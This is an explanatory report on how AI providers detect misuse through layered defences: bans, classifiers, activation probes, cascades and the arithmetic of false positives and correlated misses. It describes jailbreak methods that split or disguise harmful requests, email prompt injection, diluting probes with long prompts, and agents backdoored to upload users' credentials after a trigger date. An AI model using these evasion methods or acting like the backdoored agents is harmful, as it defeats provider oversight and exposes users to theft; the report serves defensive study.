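# Layered detection of harmful AI outputs when the adversary cannot be identified

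## What does it mean to screen for harm without knowing who the adversary is?

Companies that offer large AI models to the public, called providers in this report, screen the traffic to those models for misuse, which ranges from fraud and hacking to weapons work and covert copying of the models themselves. The model often works as an agent, running in a loop and calling tools such as a browser or a mail program, so that it acts as well as writes. The provider runs the model and can see what users send and what the model does in reply, but it usually cannot tell who the users are or what they want the answers for.

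Suppose a provider serves a million sessions a day, where a session is one continuous conversation or agent run, after which the model starts afresh. A hundred of these sessions are harmful. In one, a user asks outright for software that will lock up a hospital's files for ransom. In another, a user asks how a known flaw in a web server works, using the same words a system administrator would. Thirty more belong to a single operation, which uses a different account to request each of thirty ordinary-looking pieces of a program. In another, a user asks an agent to sort their morning email, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the rest to a stranger. All the accounts have a working email address, a valid payment card and an unremarkable history, so the account details don't help the provider find the harmful sessions.

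### Four different unknowns

The ransom request is relatively easy to screen for. The provider does not know who sent it and does not need to, because the harm is evident from the text and a check on the text can stop it. People do disguise such requests, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) points out that nobody can list every harmful intent in advance, so any written policy that a check enforces is incomplete. Still, all the evidence is in that one text, and a good enough reader could find it.

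Reading the request more carefully would not help with the web-server question, because the attacker and the administrator may send identical words, and a rule that depends on the words alone has to serve both or refuse both. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Claude's maker, Anthropic, on operations it disrupted, describes a buyer in Russia who used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses. The price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches looked "individually mundane", and any purchasing clerk might have asked for them. Other documents from the same buyer described the purchases as a way to get around European trade controls, but a check limited to a request for a quote would have had no evidence of this.

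No single one of the thirty accounts is the culprit. An account is only the identity under which sessions run, and one person may hold many. Splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless is called decomposition, and the sessions or accounts that serve one harmful goal make up a campaign. Each account in a campaign may do nothing wrong by itself. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, observe that standard monitoring systems score one session at a time, so they miss harm that shows only when sessions are considered together. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, considers a harder case in which the provider has also failed to link the accounts through payment, network or device data, and each account sends about as many queries as a typical customer, so the only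 evidence left is the queries themselves.

A single account can also serve many people. One account that Anthropic investigated turned out to be a reseller's relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. The company also tied nine accounts to a group writing software for attack drones, but eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

In the email case, the user is innocent. The adversary is a third party who planted the instruction where the agent would read it, a technique called prompt injection. The provider would learn nothing about the attack from knowing exactly who the user is.

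Real operations mix these. Anthropic's safeguards recognised and blocked many requests to Claude from a weapons-engineering cell in Yemen. But the cell also hid the purpose of its work and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed the aim, and some of the requests got through.

### Why bans do not settle it

The obvious remedy is to ban offenders, and providers do so on a huge scale. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a figure of 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. (The grounds for a ban include breaches of the company's terms and regional restrictions, so this is no count of dangerous people.)

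But a ban applies to an account, and accounts are cheap. Most online platforms require a new user to enter a code texted to a real phone number, and a grey market sells these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that a code cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom over the year to July 2025. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. An AI provider may require a payment card as well, which raises the price somewhat, but the networks that resell access to AI models also use fake and stolen cards.

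Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese AI laboratories that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total for distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Later that year, Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The operator of a platform for life-science researchers regained access within days of a ban, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities. Some attackers use access keys stolen from legitimate companies instead of opening accounts, so a ban cuts off the victim of the theft.

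In the invented example, banning the ransom-seeker does not stop the next account from sending the same request. The web-server question gives no grounds for a ban. Banning one account of thirty reduces the campaign's capacity by a thirtieth until it opens another, and banning the owner of the mailbox punishes the wrong person. Bans are more effective when the provider can find all the accounts involved. In four cases of weapons development, Anthropic banned every account it could link to each group and reports that this shut the operations down.

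Anthropic also bans some accounts by mistake. In the same six months in which it banned 11.4 million accounts, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, roughly one for every ten appeals. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* describes one such case. Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, lost more than 60 accounts at once and later got them back, and its technology chief blamed a false positive. According to the notice Belo received, staff had reviewed the automated signals before the ban, so human review had not caught the error.

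### Counting catches and mistakes

A monitor is any system that reads traffic and scores how likely it is to be harmful. The most common kind is a classifier, a model trained or prompted to sort text into harmful and harmless. Pramod and colleagues, for instance, have their monitors give a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The provider picks a threshold, and the monitor flags whatever scores at or above it. A lower threshold catches more harm but also flags more innocent people.

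Suppose the provider in the example sets a threshold at which its monitor flags 90 of the 100 harmful sessions and 1% of the harmless ones:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

In the table, recall (the share of harmful sessions that the monitor flags) is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate (the share of harmless sessions that it flags) is 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%. Precision (the share of flagged sessions that are harmful) is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%. A reviewer who worked through the flags would read about 111 harmless sessions for every harmful one.

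At the same threshold, the monitor would have a precision of 99% on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless sessions. Its precision is lower in real traffic only because harm is rare there. Pramod and colleagues therefore avoid measures that shift with the proportion of harmful cases and instead report recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

False-positive rates are easier to judge as counts of harmless sessions flagged. Pramod and colleagues allow a rate of up to 10%, which is reasonable for comparing monitors but would mean about 100,000 such sessions a day in the example. Brown and colleagues report that their standard monitor catches essentially every attack confined to one session at a false-positive rate of 5% per session, or about 50,000 a day. A provider that cut off that many harmless sessions would soon lose customers.

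A 1% false alarm rate also means different things depending on whether it is measured per message, per run or per week. A monitor that scores each message and wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand will flag about 7% of harmless 70-message agent runs, if its errors are independent. Khilar counts false alarms by the week because the monitor in that work examines a whole week's accounts together.

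In real traffic, the provider knows only the totals in the right-hand column, not how they divide into harmful and harmless sessions. It can estimate precision by reading the sessions the monitor flagged. It cannot measure recall this way, because the ten missed sessions are unmarked among nearly a million others. Estimates of recall therefore come mostly from tests with known attacks. Pramod and colleagues warn that such tests probably make the monitor look better than it is, because a real adversary can always try something the test designers did not think of.

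### Layers and the holes in them

No single monitor comes close to perfect recall at a false-positive rate that users would tolerate, so providers stack several checks, or layers. Engineers call this defence in depth, and the usual picture of it comes from the study of accidents. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article on mistakes in medicine, compares the defences of a hazardous system to slices of Swiss cheese. Alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained staff and written procedures each stop most hazards, but each has holes, which keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice covers it. An accident happens only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment.

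Reason traced the holes to two sources. Active failures are slips and violations by people on the spot, and tend to pass quickly. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers built in earlier, and can lie dormant for years. Monitoring has latent conditions too. Some of the ready-made classifiers that Pramod and colleagues tested had no category for an agent that obeys a planted instruction, and that kind of hole stays open until somebody redesigns the classifier.

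Reason wanted investigators to ask how and why the defences failed before they asked who blundered. A provider that cannot find out who is behind a request has little choice but to do the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) applies Reason's Swiss cheese diagram to AI, with safeguards in sequence from training through to monitoring after release, so that when one fails the others may still succeed.

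How much protection the layers give together depends on whether they miss the same requests. Three layers that each miss one harmful request in ten will together miss one in a thousand if their misses are unrelated, and one in ten if they all miss the same requests. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for stacking safety techniques because no single one is dependable enough, and treats such correlated failures as the central worry.

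In Reason's model, holes line up by accident. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that the model draws attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". An adversary makes failure more likely because, unlike a nurse following a hospital's procedures, an attacker looks for gaps and can keep looking. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent Claude more than twelve thousand test requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's private reasoning. The safeguards stopped the vast majority, but the laboratory then built a larger operation on the few that had worked. An attacker with a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt who makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Cheap accounts also make each failed attempt less expensive.

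### Which layers block and which only flag

Blocking stops a request, reply or action before it takes effect, while flagging marks it for attention, which may come seconds or weeks later.

The first layer is the model itself, which is trained to refuse harmful requests. Refusal is the most complete form of blocking because the harmful answer is never produced. Pramod and colleagues call this layer brittle because people have found many ways to talk models out of refusing. The next layer is external monitors, which check the request, the reply or both. When a monitor flags something during a conversation, the provider can add instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply entirely, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). A monitor that follows an agent can block the next tool call but cannot take back an email the agent has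 already sent.

Warnings and bans act on the account, so they can block future sessions but don't change past ones. The last step is offline review, in which the provider checks traffic after the response has gone out. For example, it may summarize many sessions to look for misuse across a whole account, or have investigators trace an operation. Offline review can only flag misuse, but a flag may lead to a ban or a better classifier.

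Blocking at every layer would be hard to justify, because a blocking check has to finish while the user waits and its mistakes affect the user immediately. A mistaken flag takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time. At the threshold in the table, blocking would cut off 9,999 innocent sessions a day. The same threshold might be tolerable for a review queue with enough staff or a second automated check behind it.

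Timing complicates the choice further. Pramod and colleagues give a monitor credit only if its first flag falls between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the harmful goal. An earlier flag interrupts work that is still innocent, and a later one comes after the harm is done, for example after stolen data has been sent out. A campaign usually leaves more time to respond. Anthropic detected one of the three distillation campaigns, run by the laboratory MiniMax, while it was still active and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. The campaign involved more than 13 million exchanges in all, and Anthropic was too late to block those Claude had already answered but could still act against the rest.

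## What does each layer check while a conversation is running?

When a user asks outright for ransomware to lock a hospital's files, the provider runs several separate checks in the few seconds it has to handle the request.

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to pick the next token of the answer. A provider can therefore inspect the request, the answer as the model writes it, and the activations for both.

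The model itself will probably refuse a harmful request. If the user gets around the refusal, other checks can still catch the exchange. An input classifier reads the request. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it mid-sentence. An exchange classifier reads the request first, then each new stretch of the answer together with the request. These classifiers are themselves language models, so running one on every conversation takes a lot of computation. A probe is a far smaller classifier that reads the main model's activations instead of the text. The main model computes these anyway, so a probe adds very little computation and a provider can run it on every conversation.

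In the design that Anthropic published in January 2026, a probe scores the ransom request first. The score is high, so the exchange goes to a larger classifier. This arrangement is called a cascade, because a check that uses little compute decides what a check that uses more will read. The system then combines the two scores and blocks the exchange if the result is over a threshold. When this happens on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the user gets a notice and a less capable model takes over the request, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Presumably that model would also refuse to write ransomware.

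OpenAI also uses a cascade. *Exstill* (2026) reports that a fast classifier on GPT-5's thinking models identifies biological topics, and a reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the response. Both tiers cover messages, tool calls and final answers.

### From a written list to a trained classifier

Anthropic's design goes back to *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025), in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues set out to stop universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it answers what it should refuse, and a universal one works on most questions in a field. They concentrated on these because an untrained person who wants to build a chemical weapon needs detailed, reliable answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works on only one of them is not much help.

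The researchers began with a "constitution", a written list of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked side includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed side includes school chemistry and common medicines. They gave the list to a language model that had not been trained to refuse, and it wrote questions in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to each. They then translated and paraphrased these examples or wrapped them in known jailbreaks, and used another model to make up new attacks. This produced a large labelled training set, to which they added harmless material from contractors.

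A provider can change what the classifier blocks by editing its constitution, generating new examples and retraining it. Anthropic did this for Fable 5, which it had launched with nearly all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a rewritten constitution with much more detail about harmless uses. In the company's tests, the retrained classifier cut biology-related blocks by about 85%.

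Sharma and colleagues tested the 2025 classifiers by red-teaming, in which people attack a system on its owner's behalf. They invited 405 people through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, and about 183 took an active part. Each received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the system to answer all ten. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours and submitted 113 reports, none of which showed a jailbreak that got all ten answers. One had seemed to, because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

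The team also replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts with different layers in place. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against a model trained to refuse. Adding an input classifier reduced that to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. Refusal training made so little difference partly because the red-teamers had designed these prompts to get past it. Many had reworded their questions to sound innocent, which probably also explains why even the model with no safety training gave so few harmful answers.

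But this system refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so nobody could have deployed it. A later version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed content. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the compute needed to answer. It blocked 95% of a set of automatically assembled jailbreaks about chemical weapons, while the model without classifiers blocked 14%. The red-teaming result and the 0.38-point figure often appear together, but only the first system went through the thousands of hours of human attack, and only the later one had the small increase in refusals.

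Anthropic began using classifiers of this kind in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an earlier public challenge in which 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions. Four of them did so on all eight, each taking at least 33 hours.

The report assumes that people will keep finding jailbreaks, and most of its other layers find and repair the damage. More powerful classifiers check for jailbreaks after the response. A bounty programme pays $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and contractors watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. Customers whose work the classifiers would block can apply for an exemption, which Anthropic grants only after vetting them manually. When a new jailbreak turns up, a language model writes many variations on it, and the company retrains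 the classifier on them. In a test on about 16,000 red-teaming prompts, training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, though checking and deploying it could take days. The new classifier also blocked 21.5% of harmless graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%.

Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This forecast shows how much weight the company put on repairing its safeguards. It had to repair them in June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that the safeguards should have kept it from looking for. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than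 before.

### Why the request and the answer belong together

Separate input and output classifiers each check only one side of the exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploit this. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through a long harmless text and has the model reassemble them, so the input classifier never receives the request in one piece. In the other, the attacker gets the model to answer in substitute words or riddles. The answer then looks harmless to the output classifier, because only the request explains what the words stand for.

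Attacks like these make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of a set of hard science questions correctly when asked normally, 49% under one such attack, and 32% under another. The researchers found the gap between the two attacks worrying because it suggests that a patient attacker could find one that lowers accuracy less.

Their remedy was the exchange classifier, an input classifier that kept reading as the answer came in. It needed no special training. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts against the old pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half of an unguarded model's detail. The exchange classifier was a larger model than the old output classifier, so compute use rose by half.

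A small classifier, about a third of the size of the large one, reduced costs by checking all traffic first and passing on only what it flagged, roughly 10%. It can flag too much without causing wrongful refusals, because a flag only sends the exchange to the large classifier. Costs fell by a factor of 5.4, although a newer and more efficient large classifier accounted for a threefold saving on its own. Because the small classifier had to check everything, it accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost, so further savings would have to come mainly from making that first stage cheaper.

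### How the probe works

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

z(t) = w · ψ(t) + b

Here ψ(t) is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. Training determines w and b. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts the score z(t), called a logit, to a probability, so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 3 means about 95%. Cunningham and colleagues use activations from every stage of the model's processing, and the probe did worse when they used fewer stages.

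A probe of this kind takes very little computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), it uses about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, uses about 8 billion.

Scores for single tokens are erratic, and one odd word could stop a harmless answer. During training, the probe's score is therefore an average over the last 16 tokens:

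z̄(t) = (z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)) / 16

Over a window of sixteen scores, a single 8 among zeros averages 0.5, while sixteen 8s average 8. Shorter and longer windows both gave worse results. In deployment the system instead uses a running average, mixing each new score into the old average, so that it only has to store one number.

Training the probe is harder because it has to score every token, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Two answers may open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one may go on to give harmful instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared paragraph, even though nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues weight the error at each token in proportion to e^z̄(t). Tokens with low scores hardly count, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with little penalty. A high score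 in a harmless answer counts heavily, as it should, because in live use a single alarm cuts off everything that follows.

Researchers compared a probe with text classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in training. They set each system's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the small text classifier and nearly as few as the large one, but it was more likely to flag harmless science questions.

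### Averaging two scores

The probe and the large classifier also made different mistakes. Two text classifiers of different sizes ranked the attacks in much the same order of suspicion, while the probe's ranking agreed less closely with the large classifier's. This is the property that stacked layers need if their holes are not to line up. Averaging the probe's score with the large classifier's caught clearly more attacks than either alone, and averaging the two text classifiers gained only a little. (The researchers picked the best weights using the same attacks on which they measured the result, which flatters it slightly, but plain equal weights did almost as well.)

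In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange throughout the answer. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the large classifier, and the final score is

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Suppose the system blocks any score above zero, and a student's question about how vaccines work gets 2 from the probe and −3 from the classifier. The final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the student gets an answer. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the second stage can outweigh the first while both still count toward the final score.

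Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which means that it scored the traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems:

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
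| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and large classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the best supported of these results. The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from a year earlier, but its rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so much of the improvement came from something other than the new architecture.

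The evidence on robustness is weaker than the 1,736 hours of red-teaming suggest. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four high-risk jailbreaks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The team also changed the rewards and half the questions between rounds. Bounty hunters are also not the strongest attackers, because they found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two text classifiers, while experts outside the programme found one with automated tools and considerable effort.

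### Very long prompts and the Gemini probes

In the same month, Google DeepMind reported on its own probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They read activations from a single point midway through the model and cover only what the user sends, not the answer.

Long prompts were the main difficulty for the probes. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and an attacker can put a short harmful request anywhere inside one. A probe that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of such requests, because a few dozen tokens barely shift an average over 900,000. A probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily still missed 88%. Using only the highest-scoring token avoids this dilution but causes false alarms, since a few of 900,000 harmless tokens will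 score high by chance. One probe of this type missed none of the hidden requests but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

The design they settled on takes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest:

score = the largest value, over all windows, of Σ α(j) v(j) / Σ α(j)

Here v(j) is the harmfulness score of token j and α(j) is the weight the probe learned to give it. As with Anthropic's 16-token average, several tokens in a row have to show harm before it counts, but tokens outside the window can't dilute the score. This probe missed 3% of the hidden requests and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, although it was trained only on short ones. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much.

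The probe did worse on other tests. It missed 26% of attacks that built up over several messages and 42% of those that a language model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 14% and 21%. The probe's overall error is still only 2.6%, against 2.0% for Flash, because the calculation gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. That weighting is reasonable for a company with a vast number of harmless users, but it means the 2.6% is not comparable with the 1.4% for Anthropic's probe, which is the share of attacks that got through.

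Google's cascade differs slightly from Anthropic's in having two thresholds. The probe clears everything below the lower one and flags everything above the upper one, and only the cases in between go to a language model. Passing about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. Kramár and colleagues warn that most of the error bars overlap, so the cost saving is clearer than the gain in accuracy. Google has since put probes into the public versions of Gemini.

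Probes have kept improving since then. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) adds a 29-token instruction after the user's message that asks the model to classify the message, then reads the activations at the end of the instruction. This consistently improved detection on malicious prompt datasets that the probe was not trained on. *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) reuses a component that providers already run to speed up text generation. Its probes matched or beat dedicated 8-billion-parameter classifiers at judging the safety of prompts in many languages.

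### What the checks do not need to know

All of these classifiers and probes score the conversation without using information about the account. They therefore work on a new account's first message, and an attacker who returns under a new name after a ban faces the same checks.

An attacker and an administrator who send the same question about a web server get the same score. For Fable 5, Anthropic decides such cases by the category of work. The classifiers should block ransomware and other plainly criminal work for everyone. They should also block "high-risk dual use" work, such as breaking into a system to test its defences, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate. They let through much of the lower-risk work and should allow everyday tasks such as debugging, but they block some of both as a safety margin. When Anthropic does consider identity, it loosens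 the checks, so a customer who passes vetting can get a version with fewer restrictions.

### What the AI Security Leaderboard measured

Most of the figures so far come from companies testing their own systems. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested the leading models of four providers in the same way and published a ranking. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They tried these on requests in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. Attacks that did well on a few requests were tried on a larger set, and an attack counted as universal if in the end it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of the fields.

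| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, estimates that finding a universal jailbreak would cost at least $14,000 for the two models that withstood testing. Finding one for Grok cost $24 in its weakest field. Both figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking the models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay.

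The attacks were also fairly simple. Each used a fixed prompt, sometimes with a fixed follow-up, and none adapted to the model's replies. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, though they noted that these work best against the strongest defences. A clean result therefore gives only a lower bound on vulnerability. Recorded jailbreaks are more reliable evidence, because the automated grader missed about 24% of successful attempts but wrongly counted only 2.3% of unsuccessful ones as successes.

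FAR.AI's "Minimal Standard" lists attacks that a model should withstand and leaves the choice of layers to the developer. The accompanying recommendations are to train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and to run separate filters on inputs and outputs that take account of the conversation so far. They also include putting probes on the activations and monitoring the model's private reasoning, where a plan to comply may show even if the final answer is in code. Timm and colleagues think text filters are too easy to get around to be used alone.

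The ranking cannot show which of these layers made the difference. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the results fit that explanation. But they tested each system from outside and could not switch off its layers one at a time, as Sharma and colleagues did. Gemini's poor result is also weak evidence against probes, because the probes that Kramár and colleagues describe cover only cyberattacks. In addition, FAR.AI tested Gemini through the developer interface, where the safeguards may differ from those in Google's own apps.

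## How much does a second or repeated check add?

How much an extra layer adds depends partly on the rule for combining its result with the others, whose effect can be calculated. It also depends on how often the layers miss the same harmful outputs. That must be measured, and the few measurements so far are mixed.

### Flagging on either verdict or on both

Suppose two checks read every session and their mistakes are unrelated. Call the shares of harmful sessions they miss m1 and m2, and their false-positive rates f1 and f2. If the provider flags a session whenever either check fires, a harmful session escapes only when both miss it, but a harmless one has two chances to set off an alarm:

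share missed = m1 × m2

false-positive rate = f1 + f2 − f1 × f2

If the provider flags a session only when both checks fire, a harmless session has to fool both of them, but a single miss is enough to let a harmful one through:

recall = (1 − m1) × (1 − m2)

false-positive rate = f1 × f2

In a simple cascade, the second check runs only on sessions that the first one flagged. This follows the both-fire rule, under which a session is flagged only if both checks flag it, so the second check can remove flags but cannot add any.

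The example provider handles a million sessions a day, 100 of them harmful. Its first check has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and its second has 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate.

| Rule | Harmful sessions flagged (of 100) | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second check alone | 90 | 19,998 | 0.4% |
| Flag if either fires | 99.5 | 29,797 | 0.3% |
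| Flag only if both fire | 85.5 | 200 | 30% |

Compared with the first check alone, the either-fires rule finds four or five more harmful sessions and adds almost 20,000 false alarms. The both-fire rule misses nine or ten more harmful sessions but removes 98% of the false alarms, so about one in three flagged sessions would be harmful, instead of one in 106. Because harm is so rare, a small change in the false-positive rate affects far more sessions than any change in recall, which is known as the base-rate problem. In a cascade, the second check reads only 10,094 of the million sessions.

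The same trade-off arises in network security. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) considers a company that runs several intrusion detectors and treats an alarm from any of them as an attack. Each added detector can only increase the share of attacks caught, but it also adds false alarms and running costs.

A cascade's recall cannot exceed that of its first check, so designers tend to set the first check's threshold low. If a lower threshold raised that check's recall to 99% and its false-positive rate to 10%, the cascade would flag 89 harmful sessions and about 2,000 harmless ones. That is three or four more harmful sessions than at the higher threshold, but also 1,800 more false alarms, and the second check would have to read ten times as much.

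Google's two-threshold design partly avoids this limit, because its language model can flag some uncertain cases that the probe alone would have cleared. But Kramár and colleagues found that sending more cases to the language model lowered the error only up to a point, after which it rose again.

### When the second check makes detection worse

The 30% precision in the table is probably too high. It assumes that the second check wrongly flags 2% of the harmless sessions it receives, but the first check has already flagged those sessions as suspicious. Many will come from security students, pharmacists, crime novelists and others whose requests resemble harmful ones. If the second check wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless sessions it received, it would pass on about 2,000 of them, and precision would be about 4%.

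*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, September 2026) tested a cascade of two checks on real tool calls from agents. The researchers trained open-weight agents to do ordinary work correctly until the system date reached 2026, and then to add a hidden command that uploaded the user's credentials. In the cascade, a small classifier labels each tool call safe, warning or critical. A language model then reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justified the critical calls.

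| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | Harmless calls flagged | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The classifier had already flagged every malicious call, so no judge could have improved detection. The smallest judge cleared two of those calls, which made detection worse than with no judge.

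It is less clear whether the smallest judge was worth adding. The percentages imply that it missed two malicious calls out of a little over 3,000 and removed about a thousand false alarms. Pallakonda and colleagues consider the classifier's 16% false-positive rate too high to deploy, so the monitor without a judge is not a realistic alternative. They recommend the 2-billion-parameter judge, which missed no malicious calls.

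Sending the warning calls to that judge as well caught nothing more, because every malicious call was already in the critical group. It also raised the false-positive rate from 1.73% to 4.45%, because the judge wrongly flagged some calls that would otherwise have gone through unread.

All the malicious calls carried the same command, so the detection figures measure only how consistently the monitor recognises one attack in different conversations. A weak judge might do much worse with varied attacks. About a third of the test calls were malicious. If only one call in 10,000 were malicious, the recommended monitor would raise about 173 false alarms for each theft it caught.

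### When both checks miss the same requests

The arithmetic so far has assumed that the checks' mistakes are unrelated. Under that assumption, two checks that each miss 10% of harmful requests would together miss 1%. Now suppose that a common cause, such as a language neither check handles well, makes both miss the same 5% of harmful requests. To reach 10% overall, each check must also miss about 5.3% of the remaining requests. If those additional misses are unrelated, they coincide in about 0.3% of all harmful requests. Together the checks then miss about 5.3% of harmful requests, roughly five times the original 1%.

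The general formula adds a term for correlation:

share both miss = m1 × m2 + ρ × √(m1(1 − m1) × m2(1 − m2))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both checks miss exactly the same requests. In the example, ρ is about 0.47. If ρ were negative, one check would tend to catch what the other misses, and together they would miss fewer requests than if their misses were unrelated.

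Checks can make correlated errors without any common fault because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose that 90% of harmful requests are plain and each check misses 1% of them, while 10% are well disguised and each check misses 91% of those. Each check misses 10% overall. Even if the checks err independently on any given request, both miss 8.3% of harmful requests, nearly all of them disguised. In some experiments on software written by separate teams, combined systems failed far more often than independence would predict, but they were still much more reliable on average than single versions.

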